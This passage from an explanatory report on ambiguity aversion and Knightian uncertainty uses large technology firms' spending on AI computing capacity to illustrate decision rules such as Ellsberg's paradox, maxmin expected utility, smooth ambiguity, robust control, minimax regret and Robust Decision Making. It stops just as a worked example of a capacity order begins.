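# Ambiguity aversion and Knightian uncertainty in corporate decisions about AI

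## The decision to build and the probabilities it needs

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones. Economists have studied it mostly with coloured balls in urns. It also bears on decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), because the firms that build AI systems, or rent out the computers those systems run on, order computing capacity long before they know how fast AI will improve or how much customers will pay for it. Observers often read a belief off the size of such an order: the company is spending heavily on AI capacity, so it must expect transformative AI soon. (Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

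The observer can infer the expected date from the order only by assuming that the company assigns one probability to each possible future and ordered accordingly. The company might instead find several probabilities reasonable for the same future and have no good way to choose among them. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the American economist Frank Knight. A company facing it may order a great deal or very little for reasons that no single forecast captures.

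### What the companies are spending

Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta, do much of the buying. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital expenditure at over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026. The quarterly figures for Microsoft come from Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and those for Meta come from the company's release, Meta (2026).

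| Company | Results published | Spending, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29 October | $78.7bn | $200bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | 28 October | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | 28 October | $45.2bn | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | about $170bn |
| Meta | 21 October | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |

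Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, pays for robots and satellites as well as AI capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But AI accounts for most of the increase, and spending has grown beyond the cash coming in, leaving Amazon's free cash flow at minus $42.4 billion over the past twelve months.

Next year's figures will probably be larger. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Meta had not finished its 2027 budget and capacity plans when it published its results, but it expects to keep "investing aggressively". Outside estimates vary with the companies counted. The credit-rating agency Moody's thinks the four companies plus Oracle and CoreWeave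 could pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, including four Chinese ones but not CoreWeave, and forecasts over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

These totals are a poor measure of what companies believe, because they also change with prices and supply. Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. By the companies' own explanations, neither change reflected a shift in confidence.

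### The order and the two ways to regret it

Capital expenditure in any one year pays largely for decisions that managers took earlier. The relevant decision is the capacity order, a commitment to buy, build or rent computing capacity before demand for it is known. Amazon says it typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it bills customers, depending on the component. Some commitments reach further ahead. Meta will start paying rent on data centres in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029. According to Key4biz, buyers have already reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, and a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe.

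At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, gives the total as $1.08 trillion and notes that it extends past 2031. That is more than five times what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. The total includes energy and inventory as well as computing equipment, so it overstates Alphabet's commitments to computing capacity, but it is a better indication of what the company expects than any quarter's spending.

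A company that orders too much equipment cannot simply return it. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for about six years. The buildings last much longer, but each is tied to one site and one power supply. The resale market is also likely to be worst when a company needs it, because disappointing demand for AI would leave other owners of the same chips trying to sell too. There is little sign of a glut for now. Microsoft says that demand exceeds its supply, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects his company to be short of capacity through 2027. While such shortages last, a company could find other users for its spare capacity, so most of the danger lies in the years after they end.

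Ordering too little capacity is also risky. If AI demand arrives early, the company turns customers away, and some of them will sign long contracts with a rival. This report calls that harm loss of position. CNA describes investors in the sector as worried about both overspending and falling behind. Managers choose between these risks with little information. In April 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that the company lacked "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop (Business Standard, *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*, 2026).

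### Working back from an order to a probability

The standard theory of such choices is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the decision-maker. For each possible act, the decision-maker multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EU(act) = p₁ × u(act, state 1) + p₂ × u(act, state 2) + …

It then chooses the act with the highest total. A company that works this way with a single probability distribution is Bayesian. Its utilities can still reflect a dislike of risk, for example if a loss of $10 billion hurts it more than a gain of $10 billion helps.

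Take a company choosing between a large order and a small one. Large-scale demand for AI either arrives early, by the time the capacity is ready, or late. The numbers are invented, in units of utility. The large order yields 50 if demand is early and −30 if it is late. The small order yields −10 if demand is early, because of loss of position, and 10 if it is late. With p for the probability of early demand,

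EU(large) = 50p − 30(1 − p) = 80p − 30

EU(small) = −10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 20p

The large order is better when 80p − 30 is greater than 10 − 20p, which is when p is above 0.40. An observer who knows the four utilities and sees the company place the large order can therefore conclude that it puts the chance of early demand at 40% or more. That figure is a revealed belief, meaning the probability an observer infers from a choice by assuming a decision rule.

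A company that gives early demand a 45% chance will place the large order even though it thinks late demand is more likely, so the order doesn't show that the company expects early demand. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If losing position is much worse, so that the small order yields −50 when demand is early, the condition becomes 80p − 30 > 10 − 60p, and the threshold falls to about 29%. An observer who doesn't realize how much the company fears its rivals will therefore think it is more confident in AI than it is.

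Jassy expects sales at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Demand growing at that rate could fill many data centres without anything an economist would compare to the industrial revolution. Fitzgerald, who tallies mentions of superintelligence on earnings calls, found none on Amazon's or Alphabet's October calls.

A careful observer could in principle fix these problems by estimating the payoffs, defining the event properly and reporting a range. The assumption that a single p exists is harder to fix. Its best defence comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he set out conditions on preferences and proved that anyone whose choices satisfy them behaves exactly as if maximising expected utility with one probability distribution, even if they have never thought of a number. If companies satisfied Savage's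 conditions, the observer's method would be sound and would only require measuring the payoffs.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

Three decades earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight had doubted that a single probability is always available. A gambler can work out the odds of a die from its shape, and a fire insurer can count how many similar buildings burned last year, but in much of business neither method works. Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large commitment to expanding his works. The manufacturer can make calculations, but the result is still an estimate, and nobody can tabulate how often such estimates fail because the case is too unlike others to be usefully grouped with them.

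Knight used "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the rest, and he built a theory of profit on the difference. A company can insure against measurable losses or treat them as a regular cost; profit is what remains for those who bear uninsurable uncertainty. Scholars still argue over what he meant. Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell, in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987), read him as writing about failures of insurance markets, not as claiming that business people lack probabilities. Most later work takes the other reading, in which a decision-maker faces risk when it has one probability for each outcome and ambiguity when it cannot settle on one.

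A follower of Savage could easily reply to Knight that the manufacturer's choices reveal the probability he claims not to have. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, examined that reply with two thought experiments in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

In the two-colour version there are two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in unknown proportion. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise with black. If these choices reflected probabilities, red from the unknown urn would have to be less likely than one half, and so would black. The two probabilities would then add up to less than one, which is impossible because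 every ball is either red or black.

The three-colour version needs only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Ellsberg offered two choices, each between two bets with a $100 prize.

| Choice | Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 30 balls | 1/3 |
| A | Black | 0 to 60 balls | between 0 and 2/3 |
| B | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 balls | between 1/3 and 1 |
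| B | Black or yellow | 60 balls | 2/3 |

People usually choose "red" in choice A and "black or yellow" in choice B. No single probability fits both answers. If the utility of $100 is 1 and the utility of nothing is 0, the expected utility of each bet is its probability of winning.

1. Someone who takes "red" over "black" must have P(red) > P(black).
2. Someone who takes "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" must have P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
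3. P(yellow) stands on both sides of the second line. Take it away, and P(black) > P(red) remains, which contradicts the first line.

Risk aversion cannot reconcile these choices with a single probability distribution, because every bet has the same two possible outcomes, $100 or nothing, so the curvature of the utility function has no effect. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, the condition that an outcome common to both options should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays nothing on either bet in choice A and $100 on either bet in choice B, so it should not affect either choice. But adding yellow to the winning colors gives the bet on black known odds and the bet on red unknown odds, so people who prefer known odds switch from red in choice A to black or yellow in choice B. Ellsberg tried the problems informally on colleagues, several of them leading decision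 theorists, and reported that some, including Savage, stood by these answers after reflection.

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a person facing the unknown two-colour urn can toss a coin to pick the colour. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so the person has no reason to pay to avoid it. The argument holds for urns because the person can bet on either colour for the same prize. A company has no such pair of bets, because its gain from a large order if demand comes early differs from its gain from a small order if demand comes late. If it tosses a coin between the two orders, its expected gain still depends on the unknown odds.

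Ellsberg's choices are simple to describe if the person considers every possible mixture of black and yellow instead of settling on one. The probability distributions that a decision-maker treats as possible form its set of priors. In the three-colour urn, the probability of red is one third throughout the set, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to two thirds. Several formal rules turn such a set into a choice, and the simplest ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning.

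Ambiguity concerns only the probabilities, but planners use a wider term, deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes applied it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) to cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to results, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

### Whether demand for AI is ambiguous

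Forecasting demand for AI capacity, at least over the longer run, looks more like the problem Knight's manufacturer faces than the one the fire insurer faces, because there is no record of past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate a frequency. Near-term demand is easier to forecast. Amazon (2026) reports that AWS sales grew by 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest in nearly five years, and Google's cloud unit had over $460 billion of contracted work waiting in April. A company can use figures like these to make an ordinary forecast for 2027, but they help much less in forecasting demand over the thirty years a building will stand.

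Expert forecasts do not supply the missing probabilities. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" in its list of questions on AGI (July 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out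 how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026).

Some of this spread, though probably not all of it, arises because the forecasts concern different events. The forecasts also date when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, whereas a company ordering computing capacity needs to know when customers will pay for that ability on a large scale. These dates can differ. Google's AI Mode has become popular, yet a Google executive conceded that searches made with it earn less, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). The amount of computing behind each sale is uncertain too. Meta expects to make its Muse assistant more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The same service might then need far less capacity, or low prices might attract so many users that it needs more.

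Ellsberg wrote that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information, so expert disagreement is a reason to suspect ambiguity. But it is far from proof that any particular company lacks a single probability. Each forecaster may have a definite distribution, and so may a company that has read all their forecasts. If one adviser gives early demand a 60% chance, another gives it 10%, and the company trusts them equally, it can average the two and act on 35%. It is then a Bayesian company with a well-defined p.

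A company can be very uncertain without facing ambiguity. If it gives each of the next twenty years a 5% chance of being the year revenue arrives, it has almost no idea when the money will come, but it has a single probability for each year and can still calculate expected utility. Conversely, experts might agree on a date while a company refuses to rely on it because it remembers how earlier forecasts fared. Published forecasts alone do not distinguish these companies, because the companies differ in how they use the forecasts when they place orders.

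## Decision rules that use more than one probability

A company that finds several forecasts reasonable needs a rule for turning that set of priors into a decision about what to order. Averaging the forecasts is one such rule, and it makes the company Bayesian again. Of the alternatives, some require a set of probabilities, some also require weights on the members of that set, and others require only a list of scenarios.

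*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) describes a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets different answers. Suppose three experts answer 30%, 50% and 70%. In invented units of utility, the venture yields 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a safe project yields 40 either way. A Bayesian manager who trusts the experts equally averages their answers to 50%, values the venture at 50 and takes it, but other decision rules can value it differently.

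### Judging each option by its worst prior

The maxmin rule values an option f at its lowest expected utility over the set of priors C:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of option f under prior p. The manager calculates it for every option and every prior, finds the lowest value for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The venture's lowest expected utility is 30 and the safe project's is 40, so she turns the venture down.

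She can do this without believing the 30% forecast. Suppose she could also back a rival technology that yields 80 if the venture fails and nothing if the venture succeeds. Its worst case is the 70% forecast, which makes it worth 24. She therefore uses the 30% forecast to value the venture and the 70% forecast to value the rival technology. Because the worst-case probability depends on the option she is valuing, it is a poor guide to what she expects.

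Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper they published in 1989, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Four of their six conditions are standard. The person can rank all options consistently, her preferences have no sudden jumps, she never ranks an option below another that does no better in any state, and she is not indifferent among everything. The other two conditions take the place of Savage's sure-thing principle:

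- Uncertainty aversion: if she likes two options equally, she likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. (Raiffa's coin toss between red and black is an example.)
- Certainty-independence: if she mixes two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, her ranking of them does not change.

The classical independence condition extends the second requirement to mixtures with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow only mixtures with sure outcomes, because an uncertain third option might hedge one of the two options being compared and not the other. They prove that anyone who meets their conditions chooses as if applying the maxmin rule with one utility function and one set of priors, and that the person's choices determine the set. Savage's theorem has the same form but yields a single probability distribution instead of a set.

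The common complaint is that the rule ignores every prior except the worst. If nine experts said 70% and one said 30%, the venture would still score 30. A defender can answer that the set in the theorem is derived from the manager's choices, not from her list of experts, so a manager who gives little credence to a lone pessimist would act on a narrower set. Klibanoff and colleagues point out a problem with this answer. If the set reflects both what she knows and how cautious she is, a wide set could mean either that she is poorly informed or that she is merely timid. The rule can avoid this ambiguity if the set reflects only what she knows, but it then requires her to be extremely cautious in acting on that knowledge.

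### Changing course only when every prior agrees

Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale, gave up a different assumption in *Knightian Decision Theory: Part I* (1986), which Gilboa and Schmeidler cite as another approach to the same problem. Savage's theory and the maxmin rule both require a person to rank any two options. Bewley let her leave some pairs unranked and kept the classical independence condition:

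f is better than g only if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C

Bewley's unanimity rule does not determine a choice when a decision maker's priors disagree about which option is better, so he added a separate assumption of inertia. She stays with the status quo unless some alternative is better under every prior.

The manager keeps the safe project if it is already running, because the venture is worse on the 30% forecast. If the venture is already running, she keeps that instead, because two of the three forecasts favour it. Two managers with the same beliefs and utilities can therefore make opposite choices because they started with different projects. This may describe firms well, but it is awkward as advice because the priors don't determine what counts as the status quo. A firm whose rivals are all expanding could define the status quo as its present size or its market share.

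Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler connected Bewley's rule to the maxmin rule in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010). Bewley's rule ranks one option over another only when all of a person's priors agree. If she chooses the sure option whenever this ranking fails to favour an uncertain option over it, the completed ranking is maxmin.

### Weighing the priors

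The smooth ambiguity rule, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) published in *Econometrica*, takes account of every prior:

V(f) = Σ over p of μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)])

The manager supplies a weight μ(p) for each prior p and an increasing function φ. She calculates the option's expected utility under each prior, applies φ to each result and takes the weighted average. If φ is a straight line, she ranks options as a Bayesian who averages the experts' probabilities would. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, a loss of expected utility under one prior lowers the average more than an equal gain under another, equally weighted prior raises it, so she marks down options whose expected utility varies across the priors.

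One convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. With equal weights on the three experts and α = 0.05, the venture is worth as much to the manager as a sure 43.8, and she takes it. With α = 0.1 it is worth 39.6, and she prefers the safe project. As α grows without limit, the value falls towards 30, the maxmin figure. The weights represent the manager's information and α represents her aversion to ambiguity, so an economist can study the effect of greater aversion while holding her information fixed, which the maxmin rule doesn't allow in general.

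Three assumptions produce the rule. First, the manager maximises expected utility over lotteries with known odds. Second, she maximises expected utility over bets on which prior is right, though perhaps with a different attitude to risk. Third, she is indifferent between any ordinary option and a bet that pays, under each prior, the sure amount she would consider as good as the option if that prior were right. Klibanoff and colleagues show that φ is concave exactly when she is more risk-averse about which prior is right than about lotteries.

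The second assumption is weak because it is hard to see how anyone could settle a bet on "the right prior". Klibanoff and colleagues suggest replacing it with something people can check, such as which expert turns out to be best informed. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the rule from preferences over ordinary options alone, in the special case where the decision-maker believes that data could in principle reveal the true probabilities. That case covers an urn that people can draw from repeatedly, but it is less useful for a venture that happens once.

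Larry Epstein raised a related objection in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (2010). Someone who dislikes betting on a ball from an unknown urn might equally dislike betting on the urn's composition, but the rule treats the second bet as an ordinary risk. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply by the rule's inventors, denies that his thought experiments pose any difficulty and argues that they show strengths the maxmin rule lacks. Even if that is right, the rule is hard to use for a manager who cannot settle on a probability for the venture, because she must settle on a probability that each expert is right.

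### Guarding against errors in a single model

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, macroeconomists who borrowed from the engineering theory of robust control, started in 2001 from a decision-maker who has one best guess but does not fully trust it. Their multiplier rule is

V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ × R(p‖q) }

R(p‖q) = Σ over states s of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

The best guess, or reference model, is q. The second line defines relative entropy, which is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from it. The rule can be pictured as a game against an opponent who chooses p to hurt the decision-maker but faces a penalty, scaled by θ, for moving it away from q. A large θ keeps p near q, so the decision-maker ends up close to ordinary expected utility under q, while a small θ leads her to guard against models far from q.

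In this example, the manager's reference model puts the chance of success at 50%. The table shows the chance of success her imaginary opponent would pick and the value of the venture, including the fee.

| θ | Chance of success the opponent picks | Value of the venture | Error rate of a test with 50 past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 38.0 | under 5% |
| 200 | 38% | 43.8 | about 19% |
| no limit | 50% | 50.0 | 50% |

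She takes the venture at θ = 200 and refuses it at θ = 100, so her decision depends on how θ is chosen. The last column shows the usual method, which Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed in 2003. Suppose the manager has records of 50 comparable ventures. A statistician could test the reference model against the opponent's model by choosing the one that makes those records more likely. The detection-error probability is the test's average error rate across two cases, one where the reference model is true and one where the opponent's model is true. If this probability is very low, the manager could almost certainly have ruled out the opponent's model from the records already, and guarding against it is excessive. Researchers often choose θ to keep the probability at about 10% or more. By that standard, θ = 200 is reasonable and θ = 100 is too cautious.

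When there are no comparable past ventures, though, as in the cases Knight had in mind, the test's error rate is 50% whatever θ is. The method then puts no limit on how cautious the manager may be.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes a different way to find θ. An experimenter asks a person what guaranteed sum she values as much as a bet on an urn with known odds, which reveals her attitude to risk. The experimenter then asks the same question about an urn with unknown odds, and the gap between the two answers determines θ. This method measures how cautious she is about unknown odds, but not whether that caution is sensible.

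Strzalecki also found that Savage's sure-thing principle is the assumption that sets the rule apart from other variational preferences. Ellsberg's choices violate that principle, yet the rule can still favour the known urn, because it evaluates lotteries with known odds by ordinary expected utility and applies the penalty only to uncertainty about the state of the world. When payoffs depend only on the state, as with the venture, the rule ranks options exactly as a more risk-averse Bayesian would. It therefore shows a distinct aversion to ambiguity only if the modeller has separated known odds from unknown ones.

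### The general form, and lists of models that may all be wrong

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, showed that the maxmin and multiplier rules are special cases of one formula:

V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

The function c assigns a penalty to each probability distribution, and lower penalties mean more caution. Setting c to zero inside a set C and to infinity outside it gives the maxmin rule, because the minimum can never fall outside C. Setting c(p) = θ × R(p‖q) gives the multiplier rule.

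The general form uses a weaker version of certainty-independence. If a person mixes two options with a sure outcome in fixed proportions, replacing that outcome with another sure one must not change her ranking. Changing the proportions may change it, so caution can depend on the size of the stakes. If every payoff in the example is multiplied by ten, a maxmin manager still prefers the safe project, now by 400 to 300. A multiplier manager with θ = 200, who took the venture at the original stakes, now values it at about 137 and refuses it.

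Variational preferences have the opposite limitation regarding wealth. Adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes a choice, so a richer decision-maker accepts no more uncertainty than a poorer one. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, sets out a wider class of preferences in which people accept more uncertainty as they grow wealthier. The variational form also leaves the penalty c almost unrestricted, which makes it useful for comparing rules but gives a company little guidance on which penalty to use.

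A manager with a set of forecasts may suspect that none of them is right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the maxmin rule to cover this. They distinguish structured models, which have some scientific or economic reasoning behind them, from unstructured ones, which are there only to represent the ways the structured models might be wrong. With Q for the set of structured models, the most tractable version of their rule is

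V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

The penalty grows with a distribution's distance from the nearest structured model. If Q contains only one model, the rule is the same as the multiplier rule with λ in place of θ. The manager can apply the multiplier formula to each structured model and keep the lowest result. With the three experts' forecasts as Q and λ = 200, the venture is worth 25.1, compared with 30 under maxmin.

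Maxmin is the bolder rule here, although critics usually call it too cautious. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) prove that within this family, only a maxmin decision-maker always follows a ranking on which all her structured models agree. She is pessimistic about which model is right but does not worry that they are all wrong. That places a lot of trust in the models if they are a few forecasts that all extrapolate from the same recent data.

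The axioms use two rankings. The first covers only the comparisons the decision-maker can justify. She ranks one option above another only if it does better under every structured model, after allowing for error in each. The second ranking determines what she chooses. It must agree with the first wherever the first gives an answer, and otherwise it favours a sure outcome over an uncertain one, as in the 2010 link between Bewley's rule and maxmin. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues take the set of structured models as given because they aim to advise someone who already has models, such as a climate policymaker. They do not try to infer from someone's choices whether she fears that her models are wrong. The rule still depends only on the worst case, although they also develop a more general criterion with a Bayesian version.

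### Minimax regret

Savage also discussed a rule that needs no probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics*. For each option and each scenario, subtract what the option yields from what the best available option would have yielded. The difference is the regret. Then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

Choose f to minimise the max over s of { max over g of u(g, s) − u(f, s) }

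Here u(f, s) is the utility that option f yields in scenario s, and g runs over all available options. The table shows the rule applied twice, first to the venture and the safe project alone, and then with the rival technology added.

| Option | Utility if the venture succeeds | Utility if it fails | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 100 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
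| Safe project | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Rival technology | 0 | 80 | n/a | 100 |

With two options, the manager takes the venture under minimax regret, because her regret would be 60 if she passed up a success and only 40 if she took on a failure. The rule counts a missed opportunity as much as a loss of the same size, so it doesn't always favor caution.

Adding the rival technology changes her choice. She does not choose it, because its largest regret is 100, but it raises the most she could have earned if the venture fails. The venture's largest regret therefore doubles to 80, and she switches to the safe project. Most decision theorists regard this as a serious fault in the rule. A diner who prefers fish to chicken should not switch to chicken on learning that the kitchen also has beef, which he doesn't want.

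John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1954) identified how far the rule departs from that standard. Under its weaker requirement, a new option may change the ranking of the existing ones only if it beats all of them in some scenario. A company therefore cannot manipulate the result by adding options that are not the best in any scenario, but it can still do so by adding a bad option that does extremely well in one. Klaus Nehring defended this kind of sensitivity in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), arguing that someone who wants a robust choice has to judge each option against the others available, so her ranking may legitimately change when the options do. That argument seems more persuasive for a company whose investors compare it with what it could have done than for someone who cares only about how well off she ends up.

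Decision rules that use no probabilities still require some judgement about likelihood. The manager must decide which scenarios to include, and one extreme scenario can determine the result however improbable it is.

### Robust Decision Making

At the RAND Corporation, Lempert, Popper and Bankes turned these ideas into Robust Decision Making, a planning procedure with no single formula.

1. The people involved list their options, the factors they are unsure about, their measures of success, and one or more models that connect these.
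2. A computer runs every option through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. For a promising option, analysts mark the futures in which it misses its target. They then search for a few simple conditions that describe the failures. Good conditions capture most of the failures and include few successes.
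4. The participants revise the option, or add a new one, to cope with those conditions, and run the futures again.

Lempert and David Groves applied this approach to a southern California water agency's existing long-term plan in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West* (2010). They found that the plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, imported supplies fell sharply and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. The agency could then compare ways to change the plan to deal with that combination, including measures it would adopt only if supplies began to run short.

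In the last step, the participants can calculate how likely the futures in which an option fails would have to be for another option to be better. The venture beats the safe project unless the chance of failure is above 60%, so the manager only has to judge whether it is above 60%, which is often much easier than settling on a number. Here that doesn't settle the choice, because the experts' estimates of the chance of failure range from 30% to 70%.

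Two competent teams may reach different answers. The results depend on the ranges they choose for the uncertain factors, and a team that reports that an option succeeds in 80% of futures has in effect treated every future it ran as equally likely. Analysts also often score options by regret, so adding new options in step 4 can change the ranking of the old ones. Supporters would reply that the procedure is meant to help groups who disagree see what their disagreement depends on. That seems a fair defence as long as nobody reads the 80% as a forecast.

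### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Bayesians have long argued that violating Savage's conditions is a mistake, however common, and that a theory of good decisions should not accommodate it. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler responded in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They argued that choosing one prior without enough information is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than acting on a number one cannot justify. In their view, rationality requires both coherence and justification, and a person sometimes has to trade one off against the other. A Bayesian can reply that the limits of any set of priors are also arbitrary, and ask why the manager's range should stop at 30% and not at 25%.

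Critics therefore put more weight on sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga imagines two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose a person thinks the claim's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and her utility equals money. By the maxmin rule, the first bet alone is worth −$5 and the second alone −$7.50, so she declines each in turn and gives up a certain $5. If she knows that both bets are coming, however, she can see that accepting the first would make the second attractive, so she accepts both. The example is thus a stronger objection to treating each decision in isolation than to the rule itself.

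Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made the broadest attack in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009). Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows the problem. A maxmin decision-maker who chooses before the draw prefers "black or yellow", which wins with probability two thirds, to "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one third. Now suppose someone draws the ball and tells her whether it is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, she is choosing between red and black. Updating each of her priors by Bayes' rule puts the chance of red between one third and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and two thirds. The maxmin rule now favours red, so she abandons her plan to bet on "black or yellow".

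If she heard the news first, she would end up with "red or yellow" whenever the choice mattered. Viewed in advance, that lowers her worst-case chance of winning from two thirds to one third, so she would pay not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concluded that economists should not treat Ellsberg's choices as a rational response to ambiguity. They suggested that people apply everyday habits that serve them badly in the experiment, such as wariness of someone who may have rigged the odds.

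Each reply gives up something different. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), keep maxmin plans consistent by requiring the set of priors to include every combination of a possible chance of yellow with a possible chance of red given that the ball is not yellow. But in this urn the enlarged set includes priors that contradict the fact that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case chance of "black or yellow" falls to zero, and the person no longer makes Ellsberg's choice. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, in *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2007), keep both the original set and the plan by letting the person's updating depend on her earlier plan, but she then has to take account of outcomes that can no longer happen.

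Marciano Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2011) studies an ambiguity-averse person who foresees that her preferences may change and chooses the best plan she will actually carry out. She can sensibly refuse information to keep herself to that plan, much as someone might keep cigarettes out of the house. Whether this defends ambiguity aversion or concedes a flaw in it depends on whether one thinks a rational person could need such devices. A company might have more use for them than an individual, since different managers may make its future decisions.

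The multiplier rule escapes the inconsistency. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in a companion article on choices over time, give a condition under which variational preferences are time-consistent, and multiplier preferences meet it. More generally, economists can build consistency into a model by working back from the last period. Strzalecki (2013) writes the usual form as

V_t = u(c_t) + β × I(V_{t+1})

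The value of a plan today is the utility of today's outcome c_t plus tomorrow's value, adjusted for ambiguity by the function I and discounted by β. In this form, every standard ambiguity-averse rule except maxmin makes a person care whether she gets news early or late, even when she cannot act on it.

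## How much computing capacity each rule orders

The amount of computing capacity a company should buy can vary greatly depending on which rule it uses. Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists capacity planning among the problem's established uses.

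### An invented order

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates for any real company.

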